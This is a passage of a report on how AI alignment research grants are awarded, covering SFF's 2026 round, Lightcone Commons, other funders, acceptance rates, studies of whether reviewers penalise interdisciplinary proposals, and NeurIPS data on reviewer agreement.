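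Relying on enthusiasts is risky because, if evaluators' judgements contain a lot of error, the person who likes a project most will often be the one who has overestimated it most. Discussion among recommenders should catch some of these mistakes, and funders can give less money to evaluators they distrust, but both take time and attention.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

Recommenders for SFF's Main Round had little time for each application in 2026. The round received about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Before the results were out, one of the six recommenders on its main track published a long complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. For one task, they had an hour to rate their interest in some 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds for each. The recommender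 who wrote the complaint thought they had read no application in full, and said that recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

The author also thought that several recommenders had misunderstood their own curves. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague redrew them after the author objected. A recommender who suspected they were that colleague replied that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed the complaint as a whole. The calculation in the example above depends on the accuracy of the two formulas, so a busy recommender who leaves a setting at its default can move a lot of money by accident.

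The Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the rounds, disputed some of this. It said recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, and that apart from the extra skimming, the required work was the same as in 2025. The author still rated the fund's decisions "moderately good" and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

The organisers had expected the Main Round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. The round had three tracks, each with its own recommenders. The Freedom Track, on keeping AI from concentrating power, had a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million and ended up with $31.22 million. Its three recommenders directed about half the money, more than twice as much as the six on the main track. Another $10.40 million went through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender",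 which, judging by its name, averages the human recommenders' curves. If so, the process now includes some of the averaging it was designed to avoid. The funders settle the budgets at the end, so neither applicants nor recommenders could have known these amounts while they were working.

The Survival and Flourishing Corp can object to a grant and decline to facilitate it, most likely when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. For disputed cases in 2026, it set up a panel of outside organisations, described in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). All nine members were groups that the company had previously recommended for funding or worked with, and five have not agreed to be named publicly. The company asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion or abstain.

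Early messages to speculators and recommenders said the panel could approve or veto grants. The company now says this was wrong and that the panel's opinions were never binding. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, has taken responsibility for the confusion. The company usually tells speculators and recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its staff and the funders see who gave each one. This secrecy lets members speak freely, but it also prevents an applicant from finding out whether a negative opinion came from a rival for the same money.

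In a 9 September statement quoted by Manifund, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", a backlash from some evaluators and delays in decisions. The company had also declined to facilitate some grants that evaluators wanted to make. It says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. These rules mainly affect advocacy, so they probably affected most technical alignment proposals less. Despite the delays, the recommendations came out on 30 September, in the month the fund had originally announced and just over five months after applications closed.

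Three days later, the fund withdrew one of them. Its stated reason was public statements by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rather than the quality of the research. It said it had learned of the statements and found them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". An earlier Speculation Grant had already gone out, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money.

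### Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to keep the S-process but remove what he disliked about how the fund ran it. Proposals do not need a Speculation Grant first. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about, skip meetings, and recommend people who never applied. The application asks what the project is, what the money would do, and who is involved, along with some logistical details. Applicants can keep editing their answers after they submit (Lightcone Commons, *Apply for funding*).

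Habryka's staff cannot veto a grant. They can refuse to handle a payment through their own nonprofit or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. When a round ends, each funder has to approve their own final list of grants. If a funder changes their list, the others can respond. A funder who then fails to pay within two months can never take part again.

The staff still have some influence over what evaluators see. They read each application as it arrives, give it ratings of one to five stars, and attach a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. A reader of the launch post asked whether the staff's tastes would affect which projects get funded. Evaluators don't have to follow the ratings, but a part-time evaluator facing a long list will probably start with the highest-rated applications, so an idea that looks odd to the staff may get less attention.

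Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This pays for careful work that volunteers might not do, but it depends on winning funders' trust, not on how the grants turn out. A persuasive evaluator with poor judgement could do well for several rounds before anyone noticed.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the grants have been decided. The platform expected them to total about $45 million, up from an estimate of $15 million to $25 million at launch. It had 15 confirmed evaluators by 1 November. The prediction-market company Manifold Markets said funders had agreed to give it $275,000, so not all the money is going to alignment research. The platform notified at least some applicants within about ten weeks of the deadline, roughly half the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund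 took. The platform now aims to run a round every month.

Some people have budgets to make grants on their own to projects that can't wait. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor can therefore keep funding projects that the evaluators later approve, but gradually runs out of money by backing ones they don't. This encourages grantors to guess what the evaluators will like, which could make the fast grants less adventurous than they look.

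### Panels and fixed calls

Governments and scientific foundations usually announce a topic and a deadline, then compare the proposals they receive. One such call, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, took about seven months from launch to the announcement of its first grants. AI Forge, a programme of American military and science agencies, asks universities for an abstract first, so that applicants with no chance don't have to write a full proposal.

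Schmidt Sciences accepts AI safety proposals only in response to its calls. Three calls closed in 2026, on the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability, and systems of several interacting AI agents. Decisions on the calls that closed in May were due in the summer, but by 1 November Manifund could find no announced winners. The programme's five-person advisory board includes Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist; JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; and Ajeya Cotra, who used to direct AI safety work at Coefficient Giving. The board may not score proposals, so its membership doesn't show who makes the decisions, but it suggests that even a separate scientific foundation may get advice from people who have chosen grants elsewhere in the field.

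The Foresight Institute, a small nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, explains its review more fully. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes a call for proposals that is only partly about AI safety. Staff check each proposal for fit and quality, and send the strong ones to technical advisers. Applicants may then get questions in writing or in a short call. The review takes about three months. Rejected applicants get no individual feedback, but they can let the institute pass their application to Lightcone Commons, which gives some of them a second set of judges for no extra work.

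### Small, fast grants

BlueDot Impact offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and applicants hear back in five days on average. BlueDot also gives up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, with a 45-minute application and an average wait of 12 days. It took over this kind of grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2026, so many newcomers to the field now depend on its judgement for their first salary.

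On Manifund, applicants post their proposals in public. Any donor can fund one, and "regrantors", people with budgets to give away, can each decide alone. Grants can go out within days. Because the proposals are public, strangers can point out problems and see which proposals failed to attract money, something few funders reveal. Public posting suits projects that people can discuss freely, but would be awkward for research on, say, an unpatched weakness in a company's model.

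The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. One manager, Max Harms, ran its first round over email and awarded $132,000. The fund has separately paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Prizes let a judge look at a result instead of guessing whether a plan will succeed, but only people who could afford to do the research without a grant can win them.

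### Acceptance rates

Few funders publish enough to calculate the share of applications they accept. These are the clearest cases:

| Call | Funded | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai, first round, 2026 | 33 | 581 | 5.7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 (all subjects) | 42 | 654 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | more than 800 | under 7.5% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | 8 | more than 100 | under 8% |
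| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Main Round, 2026 | 115 | about 200 | about 58% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's acceptance rate is about ten times that of grantmaking.ai, the public database of projects that gave away $1 million in its first round, but the two rates are calculated from different pools of applications. Nearly all of the fund's 200 proposals had already won a Speculation Grant, so the weakest applications had dropped out before the count. The fund also says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure is not an applicant's chance of getting a Speculation Grant, because it covers only proposals that made it into a round. Grantmaking.ai's count includes 143 applications that it screened out. Without them, its rate rises from 5.7% to 7.5%.

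A low acceptance rate can also mean that a funder ran out of money. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the grantmaking.ai projects and the round paid for 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that many rejected applicants had great ideas. He turned some down because there wasn't enough money, and others because he had a conflict of interest or couldn't evaluate the idea deeply enough to feel comfortable.

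A single funder's acceptance rate can change for reasons unrelated to the applicants. When less money became available at the end of 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard. Bergal (2023), writing for the fund, calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met the new one. Applications also rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

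The effort of applying matters too, because someone with a weak idea may spend 15 minutes on a form but not several days. The Survival and Flourishing Corp gives this as a reason for not making its long form much shorter. The same project can also appear in several rows of a table like this one, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai and Manifund. A project could count as a rejection in one place and a success in another a few months later.

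### Known people, clear plans and unusual ideas

The best documentary evidence that being known helps applicants is old. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) gives the Long-Term Future Fund's reasons for individual grants. One reason was that "multiple people we trust recommended that we fund him". For another researcher, the fund mentioned that an academic it trusted had a good impression of them. Any employer might use references like these, and they don't prove that a stranger with the same plan would have failed. But a stranger would have lacked one of the fund's stated reasons for making the grant.

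Current procedures probably also favor known people, though this is mostly an inference from the rules. A 12-day decision is much easier when the applicant's reputation can replace part of the investigation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes some grants without taking applications. According to the fund's *Initiative Committee*, two to five anonymous voters approve or reject grants to groups that the committee has approached. The committee can't approach people none of its members have heard of. Independent researchers face a more definite barrier, because the fund cannot support them unless an established charity agrees to receive the money for them. Lightcone Commons arranges this for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable.

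Some funders openly prefer clear plans. Foresight gives priority to projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. It also asks for "high-risk, high-reward potential", which is hard to combine with such milestones in a theoretical project where the researcher doesn't yet know what the result will look like. Hurried reading probably favours clarity even when it isn't a stated criterion. In 20 seconds, a recommender can understand a plan to test a known method on a new model, but perhaps not a new account of what it means for an AI system to have goals. BlueDot's very short forms may favour clear plans less, because they leave little room for detail and the applicant's record may count for more. A mistaken grant there also costs only a few thousand dollars.

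The S-process is the only one of these methods designed to protect ideas that most judges dislike. If four recommenders find a proposal boring, the fifth's enthusiasm can still get it funded. But proposals that the four think could do harm are the kind that the Survival and Flourishing Corp refers to its advisory panel and may refuse to facilitate. Staff-led funders can also back an unpopular idea, since usually only two people have to agree, but an applicant who fails to persuade them has no other evaluators to turn to in the organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses new recommenders for each round and tells applicants that they may well get a different opinion next time.

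## Do reviewers mark down interdisciplinary work?

Alignment researchers draw on computer science, philosophy, psychology, economics and law, and some projects need several of these. For example, a team testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones might combine machine-learning experiments with methods from psychology and a philosophical account of what a reason is. Many scientists believe that reviewers mark down interdisciplinary proposals. Australian grant records show that proposals spanning distant fields fail more often, but whether reviewers are to blame is much less clear.

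### Australian grant proposals

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. The programme funds basic research in every academic field, although other Australian schemes cover most medical research and projects with industry partners. Roughly 15% to 20% of proposals succeed. Most earlier studies had only lists of funded projects or small samples, so they couldn't properly compare funded and rejected proposals.

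Each applicant chose one or more of 1,238 field codes and gave each code a percentage. The codes form a tree: phylogeny belongs to evolutionary biology, for instance, which belongs to biological sciences. From the percentages and the tree, Bromham and colleagues calculated interdisciplinary distance (IDD), a score from 0 to 1 for how far apart, and how evenly weighted, the fields in one proposal are. They borrowed the formula from ecology, where it measures how varied the species in a place are. Applied to research fields, it is:

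IDD = (1 − Σ pᵢ pⱼ cᵢⱼ) ÷ (1 − 1/n)

Here n is the number of codes and pᵢ is the share of the proposal in field i. The relatedness of two fields, cᵢⱼ, is 0 if their branches meet only at the root of the tree, and 1 for a field paired with itself. The sum covers every pairing, in both orders. A proposal with a single code scores 0. These invented proposals have two codes each:

| Fields in the proposal | Sum | IDD |
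|---|---|---|
| Half and half, unrelated | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 10%, unrelated | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Half and half, relatedness 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |

A computer science project with a little philosophy added therefore scores much lower than one that gives the two subjects equal weight.

To relate IDD to success, Bromham and colleagues used a generalised linear mixed model. This is a regression that can handle yes-or-no outcomes and allow for differences between groups of proposals, such as those from different years. The fitted curve is:

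probability of success = logit⁻¹(−1.355 − 0.403 × IDD)

The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

| IDD | −1.355 − 0.403 × IDD | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.355 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | −1.556 | 17.4% |
| 1 | −1.758 | 14.7% |

About 205 of every 1,000 single-field proposals would succeed, compared with 147 of every 1,000 split evenly between very distant fields. Chance would almost never produce a pattern this clear in a sample this large (P ≈ 10⁻¹¹). Most pairs of proposals differ less than these extremes, so their chances of success usually differ by less.

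The pattern held from year to year and did not depend on the number of codes or the main research field. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, but this had little to do with IDD. Leading research universities won funding more often, but their proposals were not noticeably narrower, and controlling for university type barely changed the slope (from −0.40 to −0.39). Proposals that used words such as "interdisciplinary" in their titles or summaries also had lower success rates.

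None of these controls measures how good a proposal was. The result is a correlation, and Bromham and colleagues accept that interdisciplinary proposals may differ in average quality from narrower ones.

### Four possible explanations

Each of the main explanations for the Australian result predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| **Averaging:** a proposal that mixes two fields gets a success rate somewhere between theirs | Breadth hurts proposals from fields with high success rates and helps those from fields with low ones |
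| **Mismatched reviewers:** each reviewer understands part of the proposal and judges all of it by the standards of one field | The gap shrinks when reviewers' expertise fits the proposal, and the broad projects that do get funded turn out unusually well |
| **Harder explanation:** applicants have to introduce several fields in the space that others use for one | Broad projects do better when applicants present them in the terms of a single field |
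| **Weaker proposals:** combining fields is difficult, so the plans are worse on average | The gap remains even with suitable reviewers, and the broad projects that get funded do no better than others |

Averaging is the easiest explanation to test. Suppose one field funds 24% of its proposals, another funds 16%, and joint proposals succeed 20% of the time. Collaborating would lower the success rate by four percentage points for researchers in the first field and raise it by four for those in the second. Across 22 broad research divisions, some should then gain and others lose, but Bromham and colleagues found losses in nearly all of them. In mathematics, a proposal with the maximum IDD had about half the odds of success of one with a single code. Averaging can therefore explain at most a small part of the gap.

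The other three explanations are harder to separate, and all could be true at once. A reviewer may give a proposal a low score because the method is unfamiliar, the explanation is unclear or the plan is bad, and the score looks the same in each case. Proposals that combine fields in unusual ways also tend to be novel, so some of the penalty may come from reviewers' caution about new ideas in general.

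### Matching reviewers to proposals

The best evidence that reviewers matter comes from COST, a European programme that funds international research networks. Most funders sort proposals into panels by discipline, so a proposal that combines physics and chemistry competes against pure physics or pure chemistry. COST puts all its proposals in one pool. Applicants name up to five research areas, and the programme uses these to find reviewers with the right expertise. Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) studied the scores in *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*. In *Not the Uglier Version of Anyone*, Seeber (2022) summarises their finding that a proposal's degree of interdisciplinarity made no difference to its score, whatever the fields of the proposal or the reviewers.

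That result would be expected if mismatched reviewers were the problem, but the comparison with Australia is loose. COST funds networks of researchers, which reviewers may expect to be broad. The applicants and the scoring also differ, so something other than the lack of panels could explain the result. Most alignment researchers apply for grants to individuals or small teams, and Seeber cautions that the approach may not work as well for these.

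Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, looked at the process more directly by sitting in on panels at a wide variety of funders and interviewing their members. Panellists tended to judge only part of an interdisciplinary proposal and to favour the ways of thinking they knew from their own field. Oxley found that discussion could preserve or even strengthen these leanings, even though a panel can collectively hold the expertise its members individually lack. The study was exploratory, and watching a panel doesn't show what score a proposal deserved.

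In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, Bammer describes working on a study of whether doctors could prescribe heroin to people dependent on it. The police worried that the scheme would draw heroin users to the area. No one from the academic disciplines involved had thought of this, but the project had to deal with it. The team also had to estimate how many heroin users there were, which was essential to the plan but rather dull to a demographer. Only the economists did work that others in their field would have considered groundbreaking. A panel of specialists might have given every part of this project a mediocre score, even if the whole was well worth funding.

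UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, ran a pilot scheme that recruited assessors from many fields, taught them what good interdisciplinary research looks like and had them discuss proposals in mixed panels. Over two rounds, the scheme funded 68 projects, including one on robots that deliver cancer drugs. In the foreword to *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), the funder calls the scheme "highly effective" and reports that applicants and assessors valued it. But the funder helped prepare the evaluation, and favourable feedback can't show that these panels chose better projects than ordinary ones would have. The scheme will not continue in its current form, although the funder is considering which parts to use elsewhere.

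### Broad topics and broad sources

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) offers a larger test, using 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing between 2018 and 2022, including rejected ones. The study measures the breadth of a paper's topic and of its knowledge base separately. The topic is broad if the title and abstract span several disciplines, and the knowledge base is broad if the references do. The two often go together (correlation 0.56), but a paper can address a question entirely within physics using tools from biology and computer science.

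For each kind, they used a formula much like the one for IDD:

I = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two disciplines, and the p's are their shares of the paper's topic or references. The two kinds of breadth went with opposite results:

| One standard deviation more breadth in | Chance that a review is favourable | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.4 points lower | 1.2 points lower |
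| References | 0.7 points higher | 0.9 points higher |

Breadth of topic and breadth of references were each more strongly associated with acceptance when the model included both. Among papers with equally broad references, those with topics one standard deviation broader had about 9% lower odds of acceptance. Among papers with equally broad topics, those with references one standard deviation broader had about 9% higher odds. Papers with broad topics did worst when their references were narrow, and the penalty largely disappeared when their references were broad too.

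Xiang and colleagues describe these effects as surprisingly small, but their figures are for a change of one standard deviation, while the Australian figures compare opposite ends of a scale. Over the full range from 0 to 1, the topic penalty would be roughly 5.6 percentage points, close to the Australian gap of 5.8. This comparison is rough because the scales are not identical. The journals also accepted a little over half of the manuscripts, and losing five or six points matters much less at that acceptance rate than when only one proposal in five succeeds.

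The findings help to reconcile some earlier studies. The Australian study also found a penalty, and its field codes describe what a project is about, which is closer to topic than to references. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary, or listed under several subjects, did not penalise either kind of breadth, which again suggests that the match between work and reviewers matters. However, authors choose where to submit, and a broad paper sent to a specialist journal may be in the wrong place.

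Presentation may matter as well. An applicant can add references from another field without making the central question harder to follow, but a title that spans two fields immediately makes reviewers wonder which field's standards apply. In software engineering, respondents to the survey in *Not real or too soft?* (2025) said that reviewers often considered their interdisciplinary work irrelevant or out of scope. They advised others to keep papers narrowly focused, choose a lead author from the journal's own field and work with well-known senior researchers. The last piece of advice suggests that researchers' reputations may also influence reviewers.

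One reason for caution about the journal study is that it covers mostly physical science, with few papers that join physics to fields such as law or philosophy. Another is that Xiang and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, through the submitting authors' earlier publications and citations. They also left out many of the 224,259 manuscripts in the publisher's records because they could not match them to a public database. If these were often poor papers with broad topics, the true penalty is larger than their estimate.

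### Whether broad projects are worse

Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*, linked 350,000 grants from 164 agencies in 26 countries to 1.3 million papers from 1985 to 2009. On average, interdisciplinary grants led to fewer papers than disciplinary ones, and the interdisciplinary papers they supported had substantially less impact. Highly interdisciplinary papers did best when funded by disciplinary grants, drawing disproportionately many citations from both their home disciplines and other fields. These results are closer to the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers set a higher bar for broad proposals, since the proposals that cleared it should be unusually good.

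This is evidence that unfair reviewers are not the whole problem, though they may be part of it. Some interdisciplinary grants may have come from special programmes with less competition, so their holders never had to meet a higher standard. Disciplinary grants may also go to more established scientists, who would be cited more anyway. Park and colleagues conclude that good interdisciplinary research needs deep expertise in individual disciplines, which fits their results but is hard to prove from grant records.

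Citations are also an uncertain guide to quality. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, found that papers drawing on more fields were cited more, but that papers drawing on fields more evenly, or on more distant fields, were cited less. Evenness and distance both raise IDD, so the proposals that did badly in Australia may resemble papers that other scientists find less useful. Or specialists may overlook such papers for the same reasons that specialist reviewers mark down such proposals. Interdisciplinary papers also take longer to reach their citation peak, according to *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022), so a reviewer who judges applicants by their recent citations will tend to underrate people who do this work.

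Some of the disadvantage of interdisciplinary work arises before anyone reviews it. *Prominent but Less Productive* (2015) compares 122 working papers that had been published with 115 that had not. The published papers were, if anything, more interdisciplinary (P = 0.054), which suggests that journal review was not the main obstacle. The study attributes scientists' lower output mostly to the effort of planning, coordinating and carrying out research across fields. If the same effort makes proposals harder to get right, lower quality could account for some of the Australian gap.

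*Interdisciplinary research will never take off* (Zagonari, F1000Research, 2026) also attributes the problem mainly to scientists. Zagonari counted articles with "interdisciplinary" or "interdisciplinarity" in their titles or abstracts, in 25 disciplines from 2001 to 2020, and related the counts to citations and authors' publication records. Zagonari concludes that too few scientists have a reason to produce such work, and that lack of demand from journals is not a significant obstacle. This is weak evidence about reviewers because the data contain no rejected papers. Researchers also differ in how readily they call their work interdisciplinary, which is why Bromham and colleagues built a measure that doesn't depend on the word.

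### Who keeps getting funded

Researchers who work across fields can still do well at winning grants in the long run. Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, studied 44,419 grants that Britain's seven research councils made between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers its own group of subjects, so they counted researchers as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them. They paired these researchers with others who had similar records but funding from only one council. In 958 pairs, the interdisciplinary researchers published about as many papers but received fewer citations within five years. In another comparison, of 709 pairs matched on their records from 2006 to 2010, the interdisciplinary researchers won more grants, and larger ones, from 2011 to 2018.

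This is compatible with the Australian finding, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals. Their interdisciplinary researchers may have applied more often and also been rejected more often. Researchers whose work fits two councils can also seek funding from both. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that interdisciplinary researchers become better at attracting funding over time.

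The comparison also leaves out everyone who gave up before winning a grant, and there may be many of them. *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024) followed 154,021 people who earned biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013. Among the 1% whose early papers were most interdisciplinary, half had stopped publishing within about eight years. Moderately interdisciplinary researchers took more than 20 years to reach that point. Those who carried on tended to become less interdisciplinary, although their interdisciplinary papers were less likely than others to get very few citations. If a funder waits for researchers to prove themselves, many of the most interdisciplinary ones may already have left.

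### How far this applies to alignment

None of these studies covers alignment proposals. Repeating the Australian analysis on them would require a large set of accepted and rejected applications, with the fields each one draws on, but AI safety funders usually publish only the grants they make.

Alignment funders also differ from the Australian Research Council in ways that could make the penalty smaller or larger. A proposal that is half computer science, a quarter philosophy and a quarter psychology would have an IDD of about 0.94 if the three subjects met only at the root of the tree. On the Australian curve, it would have a 15% chance of funding, against 20.5% for a proposal in computer science alone. But a specialist in AI safety may see this mixture every week and have no trouble with it, yet might struggle to follow a proposal that relies on contract law or developmental psychology.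 So the penalty probably depends on how far a proposal is from what its reviewers know, which IDD does not measure.

Small groups of judges will have more of these gaps in knowledge. Staff-led funders can ask an outside expert, but only if they notice that they need one and have time to find one. Scott Alexander sometimes turned down ideas for ACX Grants because he lacked the knowledge to judge them, which is sensible but has the same effect on the applicant as prejudice. The S-process protects broad proposals somewhat, but only if the round includes an evaluator who understands the whole idea.

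A programme open to many disciplines, such as the Alignment Project, can fund a mathematician, an economist and a psychologist without funding anything that combines their subjects. If Park and colleagues are right about the value of disciplinary depth, this may be a good way to get interdisciplinary results later. But this approach would still leave little money for a project whose central question belongs to no single field.

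Proposals that combine AI safety with AI ethics may face a particular difficulty, because researchers in the two fields mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

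Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results make the separation look milder. They labelled 51% of these authors "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both sides. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, but also on 52.9% when the labels were shuffled at random, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics could, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

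Some ethics researchers object to the focus on future catastrophes, and some safety researchers find calls for justice or inclusivity too vague to build into a system. A proposal that tries to serve both sides could get low scores from both. Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels partly for this reason, but they studied co-authorship and have no data on how either side reviews the other. Oxley's observations suggest that bringing the two sides together may not be enough.

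Applicants can adapt by presenting a broad project as a narrow one. A philosopher with a new account of deception might propose experiments on language models and leave most of the philosophy in the references. The journal results suggest that this would help, and it would often make the proposal clearer too. But the experiments may gradually become the whole project, and the philosopher may drop the question that needed philosophy.

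Releasing the records of a single funding round might not settle whether alignment reviewers mark down interdisciplinary proposals. The Australian slope was 6.8 standard errors from zero, with 18,476 proposals. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 800 proposals, about the number in the Alignment Project's first round, an equally strong effect would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which could easily be noise. Detecting it reliably would take around 3,000 proposals, and more at the project's lower acceptance rate. A funder could learn more from a small number of proposals by sending each one both to specialists in one of its fields and to people who work across those fields, then comparing the scores. Both groups would judge the same proposals, so differences in quality between broad and narrow projects could not explain a gap between the two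 groups' scores.

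## How reliable peer review is, and whether other methods choose better

Peer review can go wrong in several ways. Reviewers may disagree so much that the outcome depends on who happens to read the work. They may agree with one another but be bad at predicting which research will succeed. They may also mark down ideas for being new. Eliminating the disagreement would not fix the other problems. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that would always agree, but make worthless choices, because they accept papers according to how many references they contain.

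### Agreement between reviewers

The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences and a common place to publish alignment research. In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that both committees decided on, each accepted a little over 40, but they had only 22 in common. A second run of the process would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, compared with about three-quarters if the committees had chosen at random.

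Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to personal opinion. They modelled the score that reviewer j gives paper i as:

score = fᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, bⱼ is the reviewer's general generosity, and eᵢⱼ is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Their estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With generosity corrected for, fᵢ accounts for 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27), or 50%, of the variation in individual scores.

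Averaging three reviewers' scores should help because it cuts the variance of the personal part to a third, making quality 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.42), or 75%, of the total variance. The model therefore predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' average scores, but the actual correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and influence each other, so the model's estimate of quality includes some of their shared opinion.

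NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If both had chosen at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed about 35%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun, so growth had not made the decisions noticeably more random. For 24 papers, one committee was unanimously in favor of acceptance and the other unanimously against.

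Being more selective made the choices more arbitrary:

| Papers the committees accept | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% |

The top row is partly a special case, because committees also consider how widely a paper will appeal when they choose talks. But the pattern matters for grants, because several open calls in alignment fund only 5% to 8% of applications. If their reviewers are about as consistent as those at NeurIPS, another panel would reject well over half of the winners.

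Some grant reviewers agree even less. Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Agreement was harder to reach because NIH had eventually funded all 25, and reviewers generally agree more easily about weak work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33% to 35% of the time on the top-scoring ones.

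Studies of wider samples find more agreement than Pier and colleagues did. They often use the intraclass correlation, which is about 0 when reviewers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement in a large European programme, even before the reviewers met to discuss their scores. It is not clear why agreement was so much higher in that programme.

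Reviewer agreement may be hard to raise. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for causes in 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects they found were small, whether from how similar the reviewers were, how much experience and expertise they had, or how deeply they examined each application. Adding reviewers helps, with diminishing returns. In the NeurIPS model, going from three reviewers to six would raise the shared part of the average score from 75% to 86%, but would double the reviewing work.

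Some disagreement between reviewers may even be useful. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, they should make different ones, because otherwise they all reject the same kind of paper. An applicant with several funders to try can benefit from these differences.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of 137,215 standard NIH project grants from 1980 to 2008 with the papers and patents that followed. Scores are percentiles, and lower is better. A score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer highly cited papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents, after controlling for the applicant's publications, past grants, experience and institution. Without those controls, the citation gap was about 19%. Most of the gap therefore remained after the controls,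 so reviewers seem to learn something from the proposal that they could not get from a CV. Nintil's *Grant peer review*, a literature survey on a science blog, begins its case for peer review with this study because its sample is by far the largest.

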